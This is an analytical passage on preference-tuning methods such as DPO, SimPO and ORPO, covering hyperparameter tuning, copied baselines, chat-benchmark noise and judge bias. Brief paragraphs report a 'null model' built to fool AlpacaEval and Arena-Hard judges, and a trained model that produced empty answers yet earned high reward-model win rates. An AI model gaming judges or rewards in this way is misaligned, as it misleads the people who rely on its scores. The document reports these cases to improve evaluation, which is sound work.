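Several of these values are at the edge of the range the team tried, so the true optimum may lie outside it. Even so, the differences are large. For chat, the best learning rate at 4 billion parameters was a twentieth of the best rate at 0.6 billion. At 8 billion, the best rate for the other tests was ten times the rate for chat. The SimPO team had found the opposite with Llama 3, where a lower rate protected mathematical ability but reduced chat scores. There seems to be no simple rule for whether to raise or lower the rate.

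DPO settings tuned on a small model to save money can perform poorly on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared combinations of settings by chat performance at each model size. The rankings were broadly similar for the two smallest models, and also for the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. On the average of all eleven tests, the best of the nine combinations at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion.

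Changing the dataset had a similar effect. The team repeated the nine combinations on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination on each dataset was the worst on the other. Training length may be part of the reason. UltraFeedback has only about 60,000 pairs, so those runs took 469 steps instead of 2,031, and a higher learning rate can make up for fewer steps. Either way, practitioners who borrow settings from another project face the same difficulty, because they usually change the amount of data as well.

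On UltraFeedback, the highest rate in the grid, $4\times10^{-6}$, performed best at every size. Zephyr used a rate one-eighth as high, $5\times10^{-7}$, on the same dataset. The results do not conflict, because the grid did not extend down to Zephyr's rate and the two projects differed in other ways, but $5\times10^{-7}$ is evidently not a universal default.

There is also no easy way to choose settings. Even the natural candidate, validation loss (the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training), had a rank correlation with benchmark performance of only 0.18 for the chat tests and 0.10 for the others. On average, the setting with the lowest loss had a chat score somewhat closer to the worst than to the best, and for the smallest model it had the worst score. Part of the mismatch arises because the loss depends on beta, so losses at different betas are hard to compare. But when Mahadik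 and colleagues compared only runs with the same beta, the correlation between loss and overall performance still ranged from -0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model's size.

Partial runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings by overall performance already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. A team can therefore start many runs and finish only the promising ones, which would reduce the compute needed to tune baselines properly.

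The study's main weakness is that it used only one seed per setting. Some of the changes in ranking between model sizes may be due to chance, especially at 0.6 billion parameters, where two model judges ranked different settings highest, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for a spread of 295 points.

### The best of twenty runs

Searching through many settings raises the best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose that a new method and its baseline are equally good, that every run's score varies by chance around the same average, and that the standard deviation is 1.5 points. One team runs the baseline once at its default settings, tries $n$ settings for the new method, and reports the best. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is

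$$1.5 \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. The expression $n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the density of the largest of $n$ draws, because any one of them can be the largest and the other $n-1$ must then fall below it.

| Settings tried | Expected gain in standard deviations | Expected gain in points |
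|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.80 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 3.35 |

With 20 settings, the new method would appear to lead by 2.8 points on average, even if everyone acted in good faith. Its best run would beat the baseline about 95% of the time, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest and only one is the baseline.

Rerunning the winning setting with a new seed exposes this kind of gain, because the rerun's expected advantage is zero. A rerun can't expose the other effect of unequal tuning, which arises when settings do matter, as they did for Qwen3. A well-chosen setting then stays good on a second run, and the tuned model is better than the untuned baseline. Only tuning the baseline can show whether it would have improved just as much with the same effort.

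Validation loss is unreliable, which makes both problems worse. If the loss on held-out pairs cannot identify good settings, teams have a strong reason to choose settings by benchmark score, and the convenient benchmark is often the one they plan to report.

### A higher peak or a wider plateau

In "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO" (the asterisk stands for the first letters of the methods' names), Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticized a practice they described as common. Researchers search a grid of settings for a new method, then compare its best result with a baseline at fixed default settings. Few users can run such a large search, so Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues asked which method is most likely to do well when the search is small.

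The team, from Microsoft and the University of Southern California, compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their name for DPO with length normalization:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\, h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\beta\, h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on one dataset about helpfulness and safety and tested it on prompts from another. A separate reward model scored the answers. The experiments took roughly 86,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors.

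At their best settings, the three methods scored nearly the same. DPO's answers averaged 1.6, and the averages for the other two methods were within 0.05 of that. In direct comparisons, the reward model scored SimPO's answer higher than DPO's 51.1% of the time and lower 47.5% of the time. SimPO's clearest advantage was that its answers were 23% shorter than DPO's.

Even SimPO's small lead in score may come partly from the hyperparameter search. The team tried 24 combinations of beta and margin for SimPO but only five betas for DPO, so SimPO had more chances to get a high score by luck.

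The methods differed more away from their best settings. When the team compared the runs at each method's 75th percentile, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. They called this a sharp drop, though it was only about three points in this comparison. Their charts of all the runs show that SimPO and LN-DPO scored higher than DPO on average. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. The team recommended SimPO as a starting point, mainly because it was less sensitive to its settings.

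How robust a method appears depends on the choice of grid. The learning rates in this grid ran from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$, or from 2 to 40 times Zephyr's rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. A grid centered on Zephyr's rate might have produced fewer failed DPO runs. However, SimPO was more robust than DPO at the same high rates. The study covers only one model and one pair of datasets.

Robustness to tuning and a higher best score are different advantages, and which matters more depends on the user's tuning budget. Suppose method A scores 50 at a quarter of the settings in a grid and 40 at the rest, while method B scores 47 everywhere. Someone who tries one random setting can expect 42.5 from A and 47 from B. With four tries, A's expected best score is 46.8, slightly below B's. With five it is 47.6, and with ten it is 49.4. A large laboratory should therefore prefer A and a student with one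 graphics processor should prefer B, but a table showing only each method's best score would lead both to choose A.

Papers could answer both questions by reporting the expected best score for several tuning budgets. This would need no extra training, since a team that has searched a grid already has all the scores.

### Baselines copied from earlier papers

Tuning can also be unequal when the baseline's score comes from someone else's paper. A 2025 conference paper by Gorbatovski and colleagues is a clear example. They proposed updating the reference model during DPO, IPO and KTO training, either by blending a fraction of the current model into it at every step or by replacing it with the current model at fixed intervals.

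For the base version of Llama 3 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 scores for the ordinary methods of 18.2 for DPO, 14.4 for IPO and 14.2 for KTO. They took these figures from the SimPO paper, and say they did so because they had replicated its set-up.

For each of their own methods, they tried 13 settings on this benchmark: eight blending fractions and five intervals. One interval was 256 steps. With about 61,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, a full run lasts fewer than 500 steps, so at this setting the reference model is replaced only once, just after the halfway point, and the run is otherwise ordinary training.

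| Method | Copied baseline | One replacement of the reference model | Best of 13 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 19.3 | 29.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

The gains for DPO and IPO are far too large to come from picking the best of 13 equivalent runs, which would add about 2.5 points under the assumptions above. They also grow fairly steadily as updates become more frequent, as a real effect would. The team was restrained about KTO. In the main results, KTO used the same update settings as the other methods and gave only 14.7 and 16.5.

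KTO's 6.5-point gain after a single replacement is harder to interpret. The replacement may help KTO greatly, or ordinary KTO might have scored well above 14.2 in this team's own code, in which case much of the gain comes from the set-up. Training ordinary KTO once in the same code would have shown which explanation was right.

The set-ups differ. On the same benchmark, Gorbatovski and colleagues' SFT model scored 8.5, while the one used by Meng and colleagues, the SimPO team, had scored 6.2. The two teams also used different learning-rate schedules. For the experiments on Llama 3's instruct version, Gorbatovski and colleagues built each preference pair from the best and worst of eight responses, whereas Meng and colleagues had used five. The copied baselines in those experiments came from models trained on different preference data.

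Gorbatovski and colleagues found a smaller advantage in experiments where they trained the baselines themselves. They used Pythia, an older family of open models, at three sizes and on two tasks, and had GPT-4 compare the answers. They chose their update settings on the smallest model, then compared two versions of their method with ordinary DPO at each size and on each task. Their method won eight of the twelve comparisons and lost four.

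They also tested whether adjusting beta could have the same effect, since a changing reference model loosens the constraint on how far training can move the model. On the smallest Pythia model it could not, as ordinary DPO got worse at distances from the SFT model where the new method was still improving. This is good evidence for changing the reference model. The 9.5-point gain on Llama 3 is less secure, because no one retuned the DPO baseline for that setup.

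Copying a baseline's reported score can be the better choice. It saves computing time, and another team's score may be better than one from a poorly tuned run by researchers who want their own method to win. Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt their set-ups to make comparisons fairer. But a copied score stays fixed while each new method gets its own hyperparameter search, so the comparison increasingly favors new methods.

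### How well SimPO's authors tuned the alternatives

Gorbatovski and colleagues borrowed scores from Meng and colleagues, who had tuned the methods more thoroughly than most. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning and reported weak baselines as a result. They searched the same four learning rates separately for every method, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, along with several values of each method's own settings. For the base version of Llama 3, they chose the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) by testing DPO and then used it for every method, which would favor DPO if it favored any method.

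The tuning budgets were unequal. If the team ran every combination, it tried 12 settings for DPO, which had three betas, and 48 for SimPO, which had two betas and six margins. R-DPO would also have had 48, and SLiC-HF 64. Methods with more hyperparameters of their own get larger grids. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 48 equivalent runs would beat the best of 12 by about 0.9 points on average. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, so luck in the larger search is unlikely to explain its leads.

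The search ranges are a more serious concern than the number of runs. For DPO, the team tried betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but Tunstall and Beeching recommend going as high as 1. The team also trained KTO with a different optimizer than its inventors used, which might have hurt its results. None of this shows that the baselines were weak, but even a thorough search can miss a good setting outside its range, as SimPO's own beta of 10 demonstrates.

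A comparison can be unfair even when each method gets the same number of runs. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a set of experiments from Hugging Face, tested DPO, IPO and KTO at ten beta values each on two models, for 60 runs in all. This is much fairer than comparing a tuned method with one left at its default settings. But every method used the same learning rate, and Meng and colleagues found that the best rate varies from method to method. A rate that suits DPO would put IPO and KTO at a disadvantage at every beta.

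### Losses without settings

Some later variants are presented as making tuning unnecessary, but they only reduce the number of settings to tune. SimPER, for example, has no beta, margin or reference model. Like a robust loss, it is attractive because it leaves less for a user to get wrong, but every training run still needs a learning rate, a batch size and a number of passes through the data. In the SimPO developers' experience, the learning rate matters most and a well-chosen margin brings only a modest improvement, so removing the margin eliminates one of the less troublesome settings.

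A win by a loss with no settings of its own can be stronger evidence than its margin suggests. If a team tries four learning rates for that loss and 48 combinations of settings for SimPO, the larger search gives SimPO an advantage of about 1.8 points by chance, under the same assumptions as before. If the team instead runs SimPO at settings published for another model, the baseline may again be poorly tuned, and the Qwen3 results show how badly borrowed settings can perform.

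## Can the usual tests tell the variants apart?

Variant papers mostly rely on three chat tests, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in 2024 that every academic paper uses tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. A judge model scores the responses, so testing one model costs only $10 to $20. These tests are good at separating strong models from weak ones, but separating two copies of the same model that differ only in the loss function used to train them is much harder.

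### How the tests work

| Test | Prompts | Opponent | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult requests | An older GPT-4 | Picks one of five levels of preference, twice |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions with follow-ups | None | Grades each answer from 1 to 10 |

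AlpacaEval 2 uses fairly simple English instructions. The model that supplies the opposing answers also judges each pair, and the two answers appear in random order. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts drawn from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. A language model rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the team sampled the 500 from the highest-rated topics. For each prompt, a judge model writes its own solution, compares two answers, then repeats the comparison with their order reversed. A Bradley-Terry model converts the resulting 1,000 judgments into a win rate.

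*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 grades the two answers separately, and the score is the average of all 160 grades.

The tests all compare two variants indirectly. A paper reports each variant's score against the same opponent, or its average grade, and the difference between the two variants.

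Li and colleagues counted a test as separating two models when the models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Among 20 well-known models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2% and MT-Bench only 22.6%. These models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 Chat and differed far more than variants trained from one base model do. MT-Bench's ranking still had a correlation of about 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's, so a test can rank a wide range of models well without separating similar ones.

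### Sampling error

A different set of 805 equally good prompts would give a slightly different win rate. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a 25% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 points if every comparison is scored as a win or a loss. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities instead, so the real error is somewhat smaller.

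The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If we treat the prompts as unpaired, as though each model had answered a different set, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2}$, or about 2.1 points. A lead must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.2 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Applying the same formula to SimPO's leads over DPO in its original paper gives the following rough results:

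| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2 lead | In standard errors | Arena-Hard lead | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 6.4 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 5.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Four of the eight leads pass the 1.96 threshold. Some of the smaller gaps in other comparisons fall far below it, including ORPO's lead of 0.3 points over Zephyr on AlpacaEval 2 and CPO's lead of 1.6 points over SimPO on Arena-Hard.

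MT-Bench is even worse at telling the variants apart. If grades have a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, a model's average has a standard error of 0.16 to 0.22, depending on how closely the grades for a question and its follow-up agree. The 0.36-point gain from adding DPO to Zephyr's first round of SFT would then be only 1.1 to 1.6 times the standard error of the difference in an unpaired comparison.

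### Pairing by prompt

The unpaired calculation discards useful information, because both models answer the same prompts. A prompt on which GPT-4 Turbo is hard to beat is hard for both, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Miller recommends taking the difference on each prompt, which gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

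where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the AlpacaEval example falls from 2.2 to 1.5 points, and the lead needed for significance falls from 4.2 to 3.0.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about the same as one model's own error, which is what a correlation of 0.5 implies. Those measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they are only a rough guide for win rates. If the correlation is similar here, all eight of SimPO's leads become significant except the 1.2-point lead on Arena-Hard.

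A paired comparison requires the verdict on every prompt, which a table of averages does not contain. Readers can make this comparison only if researchers release their models' answers or the judge's verdicts.

### Variation between training runs

Even a paired comparison treats the two trained models as fixed. It can show that one model is better than the other, but a claim about a new loss covers every model the loss might produce. Those models vary with the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of training examples. Neither pairing by prompt nor adding more prompts accounts for this variation.

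*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much win rates vary between seeds. It reports results for three small models trained with online DPO on a harmlessness task, using two ways of selecting data and three seeds for each combination of model and method. With GPT-5 mini as judge, the standard deviation of the win rate between seeds ranged from 1.0 to 5.2 percentage points. Three runs give only a crude estimate, and online training may vary more or less than offline training.

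If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points, near the low end of that range, then with one run per method the standard error of the difference rises from 1.5 to 2.6 points, and the lead needed for significance rises from 3.0 to 5.1. Five seeds per method would reduce the required lead to about 3.5 points.

By this stricter standard, two of SimPO's four leads on AlpacaEval 2 are inconclusive on their own. But the four leads average 5.0 points, which is about 2.7 standard errors even if all four share exactly the same prompt error. SimPO's overall lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though this does not show whether the loss or the tuning was responsible.

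### Longer answers and length control

More prompts and more seeds cannot correct a judge's consistent bias. The best-known bias is a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and inserted a reworded copy of each list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time, but length could still influence its judgments. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

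In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added length control. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three components:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\tanh\big(\Delta/s\big) + \psi\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The weights $\phi$ and $\psi$ are specific to each model. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little effect. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers had been the same length.

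With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was given the same requests for detail and concision. A Mistral model trained with KTO, whose answers were about 80% longer than Claude 3 Opus's, had led Claude by 33.2% to 29.0%, but after the correction Claude led by 40.4% to 29.7%. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

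Length control does not correct for lists, confident tone or a judge's preference for its own style. Li and colleagues developed a correction for Arena-Hard that covers headings, bold text and lists as well as length. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without this correction, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with it.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. This shows that an answer with no useful content can score very high on these tests. The answer was deliberately designed to attack the judge, so the result is not evidence that any variant's score was fraudulent.

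Ordinary training can produce a similar failure by accident. Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on preferences labeled by a reward model, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The reward model still gave the trained model a win rate above 70%. A strong general-purpose judge would probably make this mistake less often, but the result shows that a win rate can rise even when the model is useless.

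Lambert gave a milder example in Interconnects, describing PPO models that did well on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

### How repeatable are the judges?

Zheng and colleagues helped establish the use of language models as judges by showing that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. But GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70% (guessing would give 50%) when the two models being compared were closely matched, as variants of DPO usually are.

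The same judge can also give different results when it scores the same answers again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran a newer version of Arena-Hard three times with the same answers, the same version of GPT-4.1 as judge, and the judge's randomness setting at zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between any two runs, the outcome changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts, but most of the changes canceled out. A one-point lead could therefore result from rerunning the judge.

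Changing the judge's instructions had a larger effect. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the score fell by 4.1 points, as much as the gains reported for many variants. Comparing a new result with one copied from an earlier paper is risky unless the same judge scored both under the same instructions.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran all three tests ten times, using up to four judges and ten general chat models. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict between runs about 5% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Yorke's figure is higher, probably because Yorke compared more closely matched models and used a finer scale. On MT-Bench, the average grade ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 depending on the judge.

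With Gemini as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably tell apart the models in four of the nine neighboring pairs on AlpacaEval 2, or in six of the nine on Arena-Hard. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. A perfectly consistent judge would have left almost as many pairs unresolved, so adding prompts would help more than running the judge again.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that upgrading the judge model does not always improve reliability. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a test with 100 questions, each judged once, can be expected to contain about 14 incorrect pairwise outcomes, and a majority vote over 11 judgments per question reduces this to about five.

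### Testing many variants at once

A 5% significance level allows for occasional false positives, and they accumulate as the number of variants grows. Suppose 19 variants are all exactly as good as DPO, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring its variant better. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false winner is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 19 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0026, which keeps the chance of any false winner at or below 5%. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, applied this threshold to 20 methods, including DPO. ORPO's 4.1-point gain had a p-value of 0.013 and did not meet the threshold.

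The tests are rarely independent. If all 19 variants share one DPO run as their baseline, and every run has the same amount of error, the chance of at least one false winner drops to about a third. But false winners then tend to appear together, because a DPO run that scores low by chance makes every variant look better. The Bonferroni correction remains valid, though stricter than necessary.

A correction within one study cannot account for variants that other researchers tried and abandoned. If twenty groups each test one idea and only those with a significant gain publish, the literature can fill up with false winners even if every paper reports its single test honestly. Nobody knows how many attempts went unpublished, so it isn't clear what number to divide the significance threshold by.

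### Shared blind spots

Reports from several groups that their variants beat DPO are more convincing if the groups' errors are independent. But many of the variant papers trained Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, whose original ratings came from GPT-4, and used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. A loss that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely could therefore beat DPO in many papers, even if people would not prefer the resulting model's answers.

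Suppose each paper's result has an independent error of 3 points and all papers share a further error of 2 points. One paper's total error is then $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}$, or 3.6 points. Averaging ten papers reduces it to 2.2, but averaging even a hundred leaves it above 2. A second paper with a different base model, human-written preferences and a different kind of test would be more useful than several repetitions of the usual set-up.

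Li makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that variant papers differ too much in their models, data and tests to be compared. Different versions of the data, settings and judge do make scores hard to compare across papers, but the ingredients the papers share still leave them open to the same biases.

### Noise can also hide real gains

A variant may be better than DPO even if a test finds no statistically significant difference. Suppose its true advantage on AlpacaEval 2 is 2 points and the paired standard error is 1.5. Even ignoring variation between seeds, the test would detect the advantage only about 26% of the time. With the Bonferroni threshold for 19 tests, it would do so less than 5% of the time. Detecting the advantage 80% of the time at the ordinary threshold would take about 3,700 prompts. The problem extends beyond chat tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library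 for such calculations, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language tests were too small to detect the gains that papers claimed.

The judge's mistakes also make real differences look smaller. If a judge agrees with people 70% of the time and its errors are random, a true preference of 55% to 45% appears as 52% to 48%.

The same lack of precision exaggerates the gains that do reach significance. In the AlpacaEval example, a true 2-point advantage becomes significant only if luck raises the measured lead to at least 3 points. If journals and conferences favor significant results, the published gain will overstate the true one by half or more.

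Researchers can reduce some of this noise without writing new prompts. Wang recommends averaging several answers to each question in addition to pairing. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, doing both reduces the smallest difference that can reach significance from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

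## What do comparisons on equal terms find?

If unequal tuning and noisy tests account for many of the reported gains, those gains should shrink when researchers run the methods with the same models, data, code and tests. Several groups have tried this since 2024, and most of the gaps did shrink. However, the methods ranked differently in nearly every comparison, partly because the groups defined equal terms differently.

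### Same settings, best settings or a few tries

The design that takes the least work uses the same settings for every method. It suits a practitioner who wants to know what happens if they swap the loss in a working program and change nothing else. Its weakness is that beta has a different role in each loss. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) searched for the best beta for eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B. It was 1.0 for SimPO, 0.003 for DPO and 0.0003 for Cal-DPO, so no shared value could have been fair to all three.

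Researchers can instead tune every method with the same budget and compare the best results, which shows how good each method can get. They can also compare the expected best score from a small search, such as one that tries four random settings. This comparison is more useful to people with little computing power. Ahrabian and colleagues came close to measuring that expected score, but none of the studies below reports it.

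A method can win under one of these designs and lose under another without any contradiction.

### Taking ORPO apart

Gorbatovski's team at T-Tech had earlier proposed updating the reference model during training. In the new study, they compared DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero (a version of APO), noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). They tuned every method, trying at least six betas for each and, in most cases, four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

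ORPO and ASFT did not fit the plan at first, because both combine SFT and preference training in one stage and neither has a beta. The team showed with some algebra that ORPO may not need its SFT term. Writing $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the average per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the odds-ratio part of ORPO's loss expands to

$$-\log p_w \;-\; \log(1-p_l) \;+\; \log\big(p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big)$$

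The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, so the odds ratio already raises the chosen response's probability. The third term cancels part of that effect, about 42% when both responses have an average log-probability of -2 per token. The first two terms together are ASFT's preference loss.

To test the idea, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the extra SFT term. They used UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training.

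| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in its original one-stage form | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Separating the two stages brought ORPO roughly level with DPO. The team then multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient, beta, which leaves the original loss unchanged when it is 1. In the main Llama 8B experiments, tuning beta added another 3.5 points to ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score and 8.3 points to ASFT's.

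These gains are large, but they weaken the original case for ORPO. Hong and colleagues presented it as a way to skip a stage of training, but here it matched DPO only with that stage included. ORPO still needs no reference model.

### Scoring responses in pairs or singly

For the main chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues, and then trained on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The number of settings is based on the assumption that the team ran every combination it listed.

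| Method | Responses scored | Settings tried | Best learning rate | Best beta | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | in pairs | 7 | $6\times10^{-7}$ | 1.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | in pairs | 24 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 20.9 |
| IPO | in pairs | 18 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 19.1 |
| DPO | in pairs | 18 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.003 | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | singly | 28 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.003 | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | singly | 24 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0003 | 15.2 |
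| NCA | singly | 36 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0003 | 15.1 |
| ASFT | singly | 24 | $7\times10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 13.5 |

Every method improved greatly on SFT alone, which scored 2.6. Most scores are uncertain by close to two points either way, so methods with similar scores are hard to tell apart. The clearest pattern is that all four losses that depend on the difference between two responses beat all four that score each response separately, by an average of nearly five points.

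There are 70 ways to choose four methods out of eight. The team compared this grouping with all the others, and it separated the scores better than any of them on every chat measure. That gives a p-value of 1 in 70, or 0.014, which is the lowest the test can produce.

The methods that lost were tried with more settings, so the unequal searches can't explain the result. The result also doesn't depend on one lucky run per method. On AlpacaEval 2, each pairwise method's three best settings scored higher on average than the three best settings of any method that scores responses singly.

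The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate the team tried, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap. But DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate and might also have improved at a higher one. The grouping also involves some judgment, because Cal-DPO's loss includes a pairwise term, although the terms for single responses dominate it at such a small beta.

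Better evidence comes from experiments that change only this feature. ORPO and ASFT use the same odds-based score, and the team also built pairwise and single-response losses from the scores of two other methods, AlphaPO and a version of f-DPO. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on math problems and averaged the results of six tests with checkable answers, so the results don't depend on a model judge.

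| Score used in the loss | 7B, in pairs | 7B, singly | 14B, in pairs | 14B, singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| f-DPO | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version won all six comparisons. At 7 billion parameters the leads are within the noise or close to it, but at 14 billion they range from 0.9 to 2.4 points, while the standard deviations between seeds are mostly 0.1 to 0.3. (These seeds appear to cover only the sampling of answers, so the differences between training runs could be larger.)

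Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to how each kind of loss uses the model's capacity. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 3. A pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma(5-3)$, is only 0.13, and shifting both scores down by 4 would not change it. A loss that scores each response separately, $-\log\sigma(5)-\log\sigma(-3)$, is 3.06, and the same shift cuts it to 0.63 without making the model any better at telling the two responses apart. Training with the single-response loss therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level of scores for each prompt, leaving less for learning from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

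On this account, the choice of loss should matter most on tasks of medium difficulty. A large model has more than enough capacity for an easy task, and a small model on a hard task can't learn the difficult pairs under either loss. This fits the team's other results. With Llama 3.2 3B, the eight methods were hard to tell apart on the chat tests. On an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts, the same model beat the reference summaries between 87.2% and 92.6% of the time, depending on the method, and APO-Zero, which scores responses individually, came first. But the team had no independent measure of difficulty, so most patterns could be made to fit the theory after the fact. Predicting the result for a new model and dataset in advance would be a stronger test.

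The order within the pairwise group is much less stable. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the best AlpacaEval 2 score (24.5, against 23.1 for SimPO), but SimPO led IPO on Arena-Hard by 22.3 to 15.9. On math, plain DPO came first at both sizes. The amount of SFT data also mattered. With only 1% to 5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3% ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO. With 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its score with the full dataset.

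### Twenty losses at shared settings

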